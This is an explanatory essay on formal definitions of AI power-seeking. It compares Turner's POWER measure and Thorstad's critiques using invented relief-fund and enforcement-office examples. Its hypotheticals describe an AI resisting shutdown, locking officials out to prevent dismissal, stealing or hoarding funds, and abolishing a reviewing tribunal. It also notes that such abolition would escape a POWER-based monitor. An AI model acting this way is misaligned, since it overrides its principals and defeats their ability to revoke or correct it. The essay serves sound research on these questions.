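# Granted authority and acquired power in formal definitions of AI power-seeking

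## The question, two examples and the terms they need

In AI research, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the means to achieve many different goals. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell each argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to behave this way whatever their final aim, because money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly any task. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador suspected that people were reading human drives into machines. To clarify the dispute, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined power mathematically as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proved that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is best for most goals.

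Their definition concerns what an agent could achieve from its present situation, regardless of how it got there. But a treasurer or a building inspector can do a great deal because somebody appointed them, and whoever did so can usually remove them. Companies already deploy AI agents to automate workflows, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating to such agents involves transferring authority and responsibility, with accountability for the outcome, as well as splitting up tasks. An AI treasurer has more options than an AI without a treasury. Both sides of the older dispute might underestimate how hard it is to say whether that makes it a power-seeker, and whether it matters that the principal can take the treasury back.

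### The relief fund and the enforcement office

In the relief-fund example, a charity offers an AI control of a sum of money. If the AI declines, nothing gets funded, which is outcome N. If it accepts, it enters state G, in which it holds the fund. From G it can pay for project A (clean water), B (shelters) or C (a clinic). It can also return the money, which leads to N, or keep holding it and stay in G. A, B, C and N are final, meaning that nothing the AI does afterwards changes them.

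In the enforcement-office example, a city puts an AI in charge of an office that polices housing rules. The AI can impose a penalty on a landlord, such as suspending a letting licence, and can later lift it. Each of these actions changes what someone else is free to do, and does so more directly than any payment from the relief fund.

The charity and the city are the principals, meaning that each grants authority to an AI that acts on its behalf. Granted authority is the means of acting that a principal has given the AI for stated purposes and within stated limits. Acquired control is the means of acting that the AI has obtained by its own action, without a grant. The relief-fund AI would have acquired control if it moved part of the money into an account that only it could open. Authority is revocable when the principal can in fact end it, whatever the AI does in response. A clause in the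 city's charter allowing dismissal is not enough if the AI can lock officials out of the licensing system before they invoke it.

Revocable authority is easy to confuse with reversible effects. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the characteristics of a task: drafting an email is easy to undo, while executing a financial trade is not and so calls for stricter safeguards. A payment to project A resembles the trade. The charity may be able to dismiss the AI at any moment and still never recover the money. In the enforcement office things could go the other way. The AI might be able to lift every penalty it has imposed while nobody in the city can any longer remove the AI. (Even there, lifting a suspension does not give the landlord back the lost rent.)

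Both examples were invented to compare definitions. Their figures, below and in later sections, were calculated from the published definitions and do not appear in the literature.

### Ability, use, permission and origin

"The treasurer has the power to spend the fund" can mean that she is able to spend it, that she does spend it, that she is allowed to spend it, or that the board gave her the fund to spend. Any of these can be true without the others, but usually all four are true at once, so speakers have little reason to distinguish them.

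A person can have an ability without using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that a person has the ability to raise her arm even while it hangs at her side. The same entry separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she has no racquet and is miles from a court. She also has the specific ability when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. Similarly, an AI that knows how to run relief programmes has a general ability before anyone offers it a fund, and the charity's grant adds the opportunity to use it.

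As an example of ability alone, suppose an administrator's mistake leaves the relief-fund AI with a password that also opens the charity's pension account. Nobody has allowed the AI to use the account, and it never does. This access is hard to classify because it is not granted authority, and it is not acquired control either, since the AI did nothing to obtain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a system's technical access may exceed its authorization, and concludes that an assessment must cover both what the system is permitted to do and what it can cause.

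In one sense of ability, an agent can do something without having the ability to do it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not repeat it. The equivalent for an AI would be a system with no payment rights sending a malformed request that happens to trigger a fault in the bank's software and pays for project B. The system had no permission to make the payment, no one had given it the means, and it could not do it again. One can object that whoever does a thing was able to do it. Alfred Mele's answer, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to distinguish simple ability, which any performance establishes, from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Kenny's player lacks intentional ability, which is the kind a principal would ordinarily worry about.

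Permission to do something does not supply the means to do it. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, a formal study by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich of the difference between allowing and enabling, gives the example of smoking, which is permitted in some places although nobody has first assigned smokers a power to smoke. Similarly, if the charity's rules say that the AI may fund project C but the charity never hands over any money or any way of paying, the AI has permission without the means. Power can also exist without permission. In canon law, priests who leave the priesthood keep their sacramental powers and lose only the permission to exercise them, so a sacrament they perform can still take effect despite the prohibition.

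Sileno and colleagues add that computer systems tend to merge the two notions. In the MySQL database system, for example, the command that gives a user a privilege also enables the user to act. An organization that records an AI's permissions only as access settings therefore has no separate record of what the AI is allowed to do. The stray pension password would look like permission under those settings.

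The origin of an AI's power is a historical fact, so it doesn't change when the AI loses that power. Suppose the charity gave the AI the fund last year, the AI made no payments, and the charity has since frozen the account and withdrawn the mandate. The AI has never spent the money and now has neither the ability nor the permission to spend it, but it still received the fund through a grant. Present abilities also don't reveal origin. Two AIs may have identical access to identical accounts even though the board gave one its access and the other tricked a clerk into providing it.

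### Markov decision processes and optimal value

Turner and colleagues state their definition for a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state based on the current state and action alone. For the relief fund, "holding the money" is a state, "pay for A" is an action, and under the rule, paying for A from G leads to A with certainty. In the enforcement office, a state can be a list of who is under penalty; with three landlords, there are eight such lists. A policy names an action for every state.

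A goal enters as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count: a reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. Adding up the discounted rewards along the path that a policy produces gives the value of that policy:

value = R(present state) + γ · R(next state) + γ² · R(state after that) + …

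If the path is uncertain, the value is the average over the possible paths. The optimal value of a state is the value of the best policy starting from that state. It measures how well an agent in that state could achieve the given goal, so researchers also call it attainable utility.

Take a goal that ranks clean water highest. Let A have reward 1, B 0.6, C 0.2 and N 0, and let G have reward 0.5, since a reserve in hand is worth something in an emergency. Set γ at 0.9. A final state goes on yielding its reward at every later step, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … comes to 10. Starting from G, the AI's options then have these values:

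| Choice at G | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for A | 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 × 1 | 9.5 |
| Pay for B | 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Hold the fund for ever | 10 × 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Pay for C | 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Return the money | 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 × 0 | 0.5 |

The optimal value of G is 9.5, and the best policy pays for clean water at once. Waiting one step before paying lowers the value to 9.05, a loss of about 5 per cent. With γ at 0.5 the same delay costs a sixth of the optimal value, so an agent with a high discount rate can better afford to wait. (The name misleads a little: a high γ means patience.)

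If the AI had declined the fund, it would be in N, with a value of 0. Which state has the higher value depends on the goal. If the AI's only goal is that nothing gets funded, with reward 1 for N and 0 everywhere else, N has a value of 10 and G only 9, because the AI in G loses a step returning the money. POWER, the measure Turner and colleagues propose, therefore averages normalized attainable utility over many goals, leaving out the reward of the present state.

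Optimal value measures how well an agent would do with the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this is odd, because one possible policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say an ordinary ticket-buyer has the power to win. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. The problem hardly arises in the relief fund, where the AI has five known options, but it could be serious for an enforcement office with thousands of landlords and consequences that nobody can predict.

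Ordinary speech conflates ability, use, permission and origin. An MDP represents ability through its transition rule and use through the agent's policy. It represents permission and origin only if the modeller writes them into the states, actions or rewards. If the modeller leaves origin out, an AI that accepted the fund and an AI that stole it are both simply in G.

### Why the verdict on a steward matters

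Broad definitions of power-seeking include much innocent behavior. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help achieve goals, whatever those goals are, and gives the example of an AI that manages a company's supply chain efficiently. A relief-fund AI that saves money for the next flood also preserves options. Alexander Turner gave an everyday example in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A shopper who stays on good terms with a friend who might drive them around has more options than one who tells the friend to get lost. Under the formal measure, staying friendly tends to be power-seeking by comparison.

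Such results can do harm because "power-seeking" is not a neutral label. Turner said in the AXRP interview that power-seeking "isn't intrinsically a bad thing" and that an agent might do it responsibly. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* likewise holds that having or wielding power is not inherently wrong, and that even power over people may be welcome to those subject to it. For example, a landlord who follows the rules may be glad of an office that penalizes competitors who don't. But Turner also thinks that evidence of power-seeking should cause alarm, because relatively few of the motives that lead an AI to gather power would lead it to use that power for people's benefit. That inference requires a measure that can distinguish between cases. If the label applies equally to the AI that pays for clean water and the AI that hides the money, it doesn't help the charity tell which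 one it has employed.

One could narrow the definition by tying it to what the principal wanted. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test in which an AI works as a system administrator with only the access its job requires, treats actions as power-seeking when they are orthogonal to accomplishing the goal that a human specified. Paying for project A would then be part of the task. But it would be a mistake to exempt all power that a principal has granted. A city could use valid ordinances to give its enforcement AI control of the housing office, then the courts, then the electoral roll. The AI would have acquired nothing by its own action, but the city would be in serious trouble. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people delegate important decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure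 or out of strong trust. It distinguishes these cases from power-seeking and focuses on the latter, on the ground that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from. That is a reasonable way to limit a review of evidence, but a rule for judging stewards that made the same exclusion would leave the most generous grants of power unexamined.

It is also hard to say exactly what a grant of authority covers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI in management decisions, draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguished formal authority, meaning decision rights on paper, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. If the charity's board kept the right to sign every payment but let the AI choose which projects to show it and how to compare them, much of the real authority could pass to the AI with no change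 in the rules. The study still assumes that an organization that delegates decisions remains able to revise its own decision boundaries. That assumption needs checking when an AI is in charge of a fund or an office.

Both examples raise two questions. Does an AI that faithfully administers what its principal has given it count as power-seeking under the published measures? And can a formal definition distinguish authority that the principal can still revoke from control that the AI has acquired?

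## The POWER measure applied to a delegated budget

As a measure of power, a plain average of optimal value over many goals has two defects, which Turner and colleagues set out to remove. It includes the reward of the present state, about which the agent can no longer do anything, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because a reward that repeats for ever adds up to more and more. Their definition 5.2 corrects both:

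POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [optimal value of s under R − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent gets for being in its current state. The remaining rewards start one step later, so they carry an extra factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into something like a reward per step. For example, with the clean-water goal and γ at 0.9, the optimal value of G was 9.5 and G's own reward was 0.5. The difference is 9, and 9 × 0.1/0.9 is 1, which is the reward of A that the AI collects at every later step.

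The average requires a probability distribution over reward functions, which determines which goals to include and how much weight each gets. A convenient choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues use this distribution for their small examples.

They did not study budgets, but their definition is easy to apply to the relief fund with these random goals and γ at 1. Strictly, this is the limit as γ approaches 1, where only the long-run average reward matters and a finite number of steps along the way makes no difference. An AI that holds the fund can end up in any of five states: A, B, C, N, or G itself if it never parts with the money. Whatever its goal, the best policy goes to whichever of the five has the highest reward, so POWER at G is the average of the highest of five random numbers. The chance that n such numbers all fall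 below v is vⁿ, so the highest of them averages n/(n + 1), which is 5/6 for five numbers. Once the AI has paid for project A, it can only stay in A, so its POWER there is the average of a single random number, 1/2.

| Situation of the AI | Where it can end up | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It can accept or decline the fund | A, B, C, N, G | 5/6 |
| It holds the fund | A, B, C, N, G | 5/6 |
| It has paid for A | A | 1/2 |
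| It has returned the money | N | 1/2 |
| It has declined the fund | N | 1/2 |

An AI that already holds the fund has a POWER of 5/6 at every discount rate, because each outcome is one step away and then lasts forever.

These numbers are expected rewards, not shares of anything, and they don't depend on the size of the fund. Doubling the money leaves POWER at 5/6 unless the extra money makes a new outcome possible. But a modeller who replaces "clean water" with ten separate outcomes for wells in ten villages raises POWER to 14/15 without giving the AI more money. So it only makes sense to compare figures within one model. Turner and colleagues also prove that no state can have more POWER than the expected highest reward in the whole environment. The relief fund has six states, counting the moment of the offer, so this ceiling is 6/7. G's POWER is below this ceiling only because the AI cannot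 go back to the moment of the offer.

POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. The three projects all help disaster victims, so an AI that values one probably values the others. If A, B and C always carry the same reward, the fund offers three distinct outcomes instead of five, and POWER at G drops to 3/4. If the AI cares only about the projects, so that N and G always have reward 0 while A, B and C stay independent, POWER is again 3/4 at G but 0 at N. Restricting the goals to the purposes of the grant widens the gap in POWER between having the fund and not having it.

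A distribution can consist of a single goal. Turner and colleagues point out that an inescapable terminal state has the greatest possible POWER if the only goal under consideration is to be in that state. In the relief fund, if the only goal is that nothing gets funded, POWER is 1 at N. It is also 1 at G, because an AI in G can return the money at the next step. While that option exists, no distribution gives N more POWER than G. Oddly, being able to return the money adds to the AI's POWER at G. If the charity refused to take it back, POWER at G would be 4/5 under random goals and 0 under the goal that nothing gets funded.

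Most real environments are too large for this arithmetic. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that one can instead sample goals at random, solve for each and average the results. By his bound, with rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,500 goals are enough to come within 0.01 of the true figure with 95 per cent confidence. This still requires a complete model of the AI's possible actions and their results, which a charity is unlikely to have.

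### Accepting, spending and hoarding

Definition 5.6 compares two actions available to an agent in the same state. One action seeks more POWER than the other if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as great. Using the expected value accounts for actions whose results are uncertain.

The definition requires only that POWER be "at least as great", so an action can "seek more" POWER than another when the two are tied. Paying for A and paying for B both lead to a POWER of 1/2, so each seeks more POWER than the other under the definition. Every action also seeks more POWER than itself. From here on, one action counts as POWER-seeking relative to another only if it leads to strictly greater POWER.

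Turner's dissertation treats POWER-seeking as a ranking of the actions available at one state and one discount rate, so the definition doesn't sort actions into those that seek POWER and those that don't. We therefore can't say whether the AI seeks POWER by accepting the fund until we specify the alternative action.

Accepting the fund is POWER-seeking relative to declining it, because accepting leads to a POWER of 5/6 and declining leads to 1/2. The AI's intentions and the charity's vetting don't change this. Once the AI has the fund, paying for clean water lowers its POWER to 1/2, while holding the money keeps it at 5/6. Spending the money as the charity intended is therefore not POWER-seeking relative to holding it, and holding it scores highest. Turner proves more generally that when γ = 1 and an agent can stay in its current state, no other action seeks more POWER than staying.

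A faithful steward accepts the fund and then pays for A. At the offer it takes the highest-ranking action, and at G it takes one of the lowest-ranking. Turner describes a small environment with the same pattern and compares it to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. He ranks one whole policy above another only if it seeks at least as much POWER in every state. By this standard the hoarder, which accepts and never pays, ranks above the steward. An AI that would turn the fund down, but would keep the money if it ended up with it, ranks neither above nor below the steward.

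The measure can therefore distinguish an AI that spends its budget from one that hoards it, as long as someone observes what happens after the grant. But using up options lowers the score, and keeping them open keeps it high, whether or not the AI was authorized to do so. If a charity wants a reserve for the next flood and tells the AI to hold the money, the obedient AI gets the same score as a hoarder. If the AI spent the whole fund on a statue of the charity's chairman, which nobody authorized, it would be left with a POWER of 1/2, the same as if it had bought clean water.

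### Granted and stolen funds

Suppose the AI stole the fund and nobody is pursuing it. It can pay for A, B or C, give the money back, or keep it. The AI that was given the fund by the charity has the same five options, so both have a POWER of 5/6. If an AI could choose between accepting the money and stealing it, neither choice would be POWER-seeking relative to the other.

This follows from the definition of POWER, which takes a state and a discount rate as inputs. The rest of the formula concerns rewards from the next step onwards, and the grant and the theft both happened in the past.

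Turner proves that at γ = 1, an agent never gains POWER by moving to a state it could reach with certainty. So an AI that can still accept or decline the fund already has a POWER of 5/6. The same is true of an AI that is certain to receive the fund in ten years, and of one that could certainly steal it but hasn't. A theft that is sure to succeed therefore adds no POWER, which makes the measure awkward for defining acquired control. An agent can gain POWER only by chance. If an attempted theft works half the time and otherwise leads to N, the AI has a POWER of 2/3 before the attempt, 5/6 if it succeeds and 1/2 if it fails. The figures would be the same if the charity awarded the fund by tossing a coin.

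At a lower discount rate, waiting reduces POWER. Turner gives a formula for an agent that must first pass through a fixed series of states. At γ = 0.9, an AI that will certainly receive the fund at the next step has a POWER of 0.80, and one that must wait ten steps has about 0.62. POWER therefore grows as the handover approaches, just as it would for a thief waiting for a time lock to open.

Recording the fund's origin in the states would not by itself change POWER under random goals. A modeller could make "holding a granted fund" and "holding a stolen fund" separate states, and could also give every later outcome two versions, such as clean water bought with granted money and clean water bought with stolen money. The record of origin would then be complete, but each way of holding the fund would still lead to five outcomes, and the highest of five independent draws averages 5/6 whatever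 the outcomes are called. Turner and colleagues note in a lemma that relabelling the states makes no difference to a distribution that draws each state's reward independently and in the same way.

Under other distributions, POWER can depend on whether the fund is labelled granted or stolen. If every goal halved the reward of outcomes that the AI reached through theft, POWER with the stolen fund would fall to 5/12. But this result comes from assuming that agents dislike theft. Swapping the labels in the distribution would lower POWER with the granted fund to 5/12 instead, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either distribution.

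Under random goals, the money's origin affects POWER only if the environment treats stolen money differently. Suppose an auditor recovers stolen money half the time before the AI can use it, and otherwise never returns. Just after the theft, the AI's POWER is 2/3. If the auditor always recovers the money, it is 1/2. The stolen fund then scores lower than the granted one, but only because of the recovery, which would have the same effect on a grant. If the auditor checked only registered accounts and emptied half of them, the steward would have 2/3 before the audit, and a thief with a secret account would have 5/6. The auditor here follows a fixed rule; POWER with a principal that chooses when to intervene is a separate calculation. This ranking is correct about ability, since a thief nobody can find has more freedom to act, but a charity couldn't use it to determine which of the two AIs it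 appointed.

Changing the type of model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces MDPs with finite decision trees, in which each final outcome has a utility. Every point in a tree has exactly one history, so being granted a fund and stealing it always lead to different points. But a measure of power that depends only on the branches ahead will still give both points the same score if their branches have the same shape and the same spread of utilities.

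### What the theorems prove

How much POWER a fund gives an AI is a separate question from whether the AI would pursue the fund. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that Bostrom's well-known statement of the idea that agents with different goals converge on the same means conflates the two. He separates the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. The same distinction applies to Turner and colleagues' results about POWER and their results about optimal behaviour.

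Their proposition 6.12 compares the POWER of two states at γ = 1, using the long-run outcomes available from each. If some relabelling of the states turns every outcome worth having from N into one available from G, then G has at least as much POWER as N for most distributions of goals. "Most" here means that, whatever goal or distribution one starts with, if its rewards are reassigned to the states in every possible order, G has more POWER than N in at least as many cases as it has less. For example, the clean-water goal gives its five states rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which can be assigned in 120 different orders. POWER at G is 1 in all 120 cases, because the AI can reach whichever state has the reward of 1. POWER at N is 1 in only 24, so G is ahead in 96 cases and level in 24.

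By Corollary 6.14, policies that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay for ever, if there are others to choose from. Let N be the outcome in which the charity has dismissed the AI and taken the money back. N is best under 24 of the 120 goals, and some other outcome is best under the remaining 96. Turner and colleagues also treat shutdown as a terminal state, and conclude that agents which maximize average reward tend to avoid it. They add that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if that were physically possible.

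But the AI could also stay at G forever, so the corollary applies to hoarding as well. Holding the fund is the action at G that ranks highest for POWER-seeking, yet holding it forever is best under only 24 of the 120 goals. The corollary places very few limits on the states an agent visits along the way, since an agent may pass through a state without staying there.

Turner and colleagues warn more generally against treating POWER-seeking as a forecast. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a second leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of random goals. The first action keeps all three final outcomes open, but it is a longer route to the two outcomes that the second action can reach.

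These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues say that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect their main conclusions to generalize, but they do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also lack a formal account of when POWER-seeking takes power away from others. The theorems count every shuffled goal equally, whereas a charity would try to train its AI to rank clean water high and theft at the bottom. Turner and colleagues accept that designers aim for good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to specify ones that do not encourage bad power-seeking.

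*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever it picks one set of outcomes over another, rearranging the setting reverses the preference. In the relief fund example, an AI that ends in N because N has the highest reward would end elsewhere if N's reward were swapped with that of A, B, C or G. There are four such swaps, so by the theorem at least four times as many settings lead away from N as lead to it, which agrees with the count of 96 to 24.

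The condition is weak enough that an AI choosing at random meets it, as does a simple learner that tries each action, estimates the rewards and picks the best. A procedure that makes the same choice whatever the setting fails it. So if a charity could build an AI that gave the money back on request regardless of its other goals, this theorem would not predict that the AI would resist. For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and may eventually produce agents that take power from people. They also note that a trained network does not necessarily optimize the reward its designers used, which weakens any inference from reward functions to the trained system's goals.

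Thorstad objects that usefulness doesn't settle what an agent will do. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A defender of the theorems can reply that the reward function in an MDP is meant to represent everything the agent cares about, so a scruple about robbery is simply a low reward for outcomes that involve it. But then the likelihood of power-seeking depends heavily on how many of the goals that training really produces include the scruple, and one can't find that out by counting shuffled rewards. Thorstad also points out that power-seeking comes in degrees. He hopes to be paid every month, which is a way of pursuing money, but almost nobody tries to take over the world. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently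 disempowering humanity, and he argues that the theorems do not establish this. Accepting a relief fund and taking over the charity can both be POWER-seeking relative to doing nothing, so a theorem that covers both is weak evidence that an AI which does one will do the other.

### An AI that would keep to its mandate

POWER at G counts everything the AI could do with the money, including things it would refuse to do. An AI that would never exceed its mandate might seem to have less power than this measure gives it. The closest published definition to one that reflects this is what Turner and colleagues call sub-optimal POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows. Their definition C.1 adds a function, pol, that takes a goal and a discount rate and returns this policy. Sub-optimal POWER is the reward the agent would obtain by following pol, averaged over many goals.

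In one example, an agent faces five final outcomes, two of which it can reach only by finding the right action among an enormous number of actions. With random goals and γ at 1, the agent scores 1/2 if it acts blindly, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. It gains power by learning, although its environment stays the same.

The function pol can also describe what the AI is willing to do. This extends its original purpose, since it was introduced to represent limits of knowledge and computation, with no mention of permission. Suppose the mandate allows the AI to pay for A, pay for B or return the money, but not to pay for C or keep the fund. An AI that always picks the best permitted option for its goal has a sub-optimal POWER of 3/4. If the mandate allows only project A, the figure is 1/2. This use of pol also fixes the odd result about theft.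 An AI that could steal the fund with certainty has a POWER of 5/6, but if its policy is to leave the money alone whatever its goal, it ends up in N and its sub-optimal POWER is 1/2.

On this reading, an AI that keeps to its mandate does have less power, but the number doesn't show why. An AI that refuses two of the five outcomes has 3/4, and so does one that would gladly choose them but doesn't know how. The steward that may only pay for A has 1/2, the same as an AI that picks its actions at random. The number also doesn't depend on which outcomes the AI refuses, even if one of them is far more dangerous than the others. And it still doesn't reflect where the power came from, because a thief that limits itself to A, B or returning the money also has 3/4.

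The reading also assumes more about the AI than that it has good goals. The average runs over all goals, including those that favour keeping the money, so pol has to respect the mandate even when breaking it would better serve the AI's own goal. This condition may not last, because retraining, a forged instruction or an attacker could replace the policy. The figure would then return to 5/6, even though the account and the payment rights had not changed.

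An AI can also build up control that it doesn't intend to use, without anyone planning it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot designed to increase a person's power, using measures of power different from POWER. The robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls one aspect of the world. The person can operate only the switches that the robot hands over. It hands over the ones the person can understand and keeps the rest, which is most of them, because passing on useless switches would delay the next box. The robot ends up with more power than the person but leaves its switches alone. In a variant where the next box becomes available only after someone flips the leftover switches, the robot flips them.

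Sub-optimal POWER would leave out the unused switches while the robot's policy was to ignore them, but ordinary POWER would include them from the start. A charity that knows an AI's policy well can use sub-optimal POWER, the lower figure, to predict what the AI will do with a relief fund. It should use ordinary POWER to decide how much money to hand over, because it may be wrong about the policy.

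## Enforcement powers and the people subject to them

When the relief-fund AI pays for clean water, it no longer has the money, and its POWER falls from 5/6 to 1/2. The enforcement AI can suspend a licence, lift the suspension and then suspend another licence, and still have all its authority. Its POWER therefore doesn't show the drop that distinguished a spender from a hoarder, and an office that has penalized half the city may have the same POWER as one that has never penalized anybody.

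Suppose the AI in the office with three landlords can impose or lift one penalty at each step, or change nothing. There are eight possible lists of who is under penalty, and the AI can get from any list to any other in at most three steps. With random goals and γ at 1, its POWER is 8/9 whatever the current list, because that is the average of the highest of eight random numbers. A lower γ reduces its POWER but keeps it equal across the eight lists, because each list is one step away from exactly three others.

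### Penalties the office can lift

Turner and colleagues have a more general result, proposition 5.5, which holds for any distribution of goals with bounded rewards. Suppose an agent can go from state s to state s′ in one step with certainty, and can come back in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, imposing or lifting a penalty changes the AI's POWER by at most 0.01. Whatever the AI could achieve from one state, it can also achieve from the other with a one-step delay, and at this discount rate a single step has only a hundredth of the total weight. If γ is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.5 because a single step then has half the weight.

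A small change in POWER can still be a disaster for the landlord. Suppose the rules let the office take over a building permanently, but only from an owner whose licence it has already suspended. An AI whose only goal is to take over that building has a POWER of 0.99 before the suspension and 1 after it. The suspension exposes the landlord to losing the building, but it raises the AI's POWER by exactly the 0.01 that the proposition allows.

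Whether the proposition applies also depends on what the modeller includes in the states. If a state records only who is under penalty, lifting a suspension returns the AI to its original state. If it also records the landlord's savings, the AI can't return, because the lost rent has changed those savings, and the proposition no longer applies. Slow procedures also weaken the limit, and by the same reasoning, POWER could differ by up to 0.11 if lifting a penalty took twelve steps.

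Some uses of an office enlarge it permanently. Suppose a tribunal reviews the AI's decisions and lets it keep only one licence suspended at a time. The AI can then reach four lists (nobody, or any one of the three landlords), and if its goals concern only who is under penalty, its POWER at γ = 1 is 4/5. Without the tribunal it can reach all eight lists, and its POWER is 8/9. At γ = 1 the proposition's limit is zero, so no penalty that the AI can impose and lift in this way changes its POWER, but removing the tribunal adds about 0.09.

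As with the theft of the relief fund, abolition raises POWER only if the AI's success wasn't guaranteed. If the AI can abolish the tribunal on its own at any time, its POWER is already 8/9 while the tribunal still exists. If its goals also give each list one random reward with a tribunal and a separate one without, abolition lowers its POWER from 12/13 to 8/9, because the AI can never return to the four situations in which a tribunal exists. In both cases, a city that monitored only for rises in POWER would miss the abolition.

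### What happens to the landlords

If the three landlords are replaced with three street lamps that the AI can switch on and off one at a time, there are still eight states with the same connections between them, and the AI's POWER is still 8/9. In a model with one agent, landlords and lamps are both parts of the environment that respond to the AI's actions. Suspending a landlord therefore changes the AI's POWER no more than switching off a lamp does, even if the suspension ruins someone.

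Adding more people also barely raises POWER. With ten landlords there are 1,024 lists, and POWER at γ = 1 is already 0.999. Putting another ten thousand landlords under the office would raise it by less than 0.001.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents, but they admit they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" POWER-seeking disempowers others.

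Thorstad bases an objection on this gap. He points out that wanting to be in a good position to achieve one's goals is as compatible with benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales as it is with taking over. Whether people lose power depends on the agent's goals and what it takes to satisfy them. The argument for catastrophe needs a premise about disempowerment, but in his view Turner and colleagues mostly support a different one, that agents would resist shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to take over, but it is no reason to expect an AI to try.

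The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, argues that disempowering people can close off an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. For example, an enforcement AI that drove every landlord out of business would have no landlords left to license. Gallow's point is an objection to connecting the two premises by arguing that an agent that values its options will take what it can from people and stop them from interfering.

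Thorstad also objects to the counting of goals. He imagines an agent that can enter "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that entering it is the better choice under most goals. In the enforcement office, suppose the AI could move permanently into any of twenty harmless states. With random goals and γ at 1, its best state would be one of those twenty 71 per cent of the time and one of the eight lists of penalties 29 per cent of the time. A sensible reply is that no sophisticated agent would care which kind of sheep-counting it did, so the twenty states should count as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but he notes that accepting it means giving up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, which relied on shutdown being a single state among many.

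An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares does include the place where people live. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent will strip a region of resources if it can gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the outcome depends on the weight the agent gives to the human region. Designers would presumably make that weight large, in which case the same theorem implies that the agent would move resources towards people. Only the agent acts in this model, so the model can represent the agent taking things from people, but not people resisting, consenting or appealing.

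These objections are weaker when applied to an enforcement office than to a relief fund. The relief-fund AI can pay for clean water without reducing anyone's options. The enforcement AI removes an option from somebody whenever it suspends a licence, even for good reasons, and this is clear without a theorem. But Thorstad's point about degree still holds, because an AI that suspends three licences may be far from wanting to run the city. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but questions how much the claim predicts, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

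Defenders of the theorems could answer more directly by showing that agents with no hostility towards each other still compete for power. That requires a definition that includes more than one agent.

### POWER for several agents

In a model with one agent, the state determines what the agent can achieve. When others are also making choices, it depends on them as well. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, therefore defines a player's POWER relative to the strategies of the other players:

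POWER of a player = average over the player's possible goals of [highest expected reward the player could get, given the others' strategies]

Suppose a landlord owns two buildings and can afford to repair one, while the office has time to inspect one. If the office inspects the unrepaired building, it scores 1 and the landlord scores 0. Otherwise the landlord scores 1 and the office scores 0. At first the landlord always neglects the first building and the office always inspects it. If the office keeps inspecting the first building, the landlord could score 1 by neglecting the second instead, so the landlord's POWER is 1. The office's POWER is also 1, because it scores 1 by inspecting the first building as long as the landlord keeps neglecting it.

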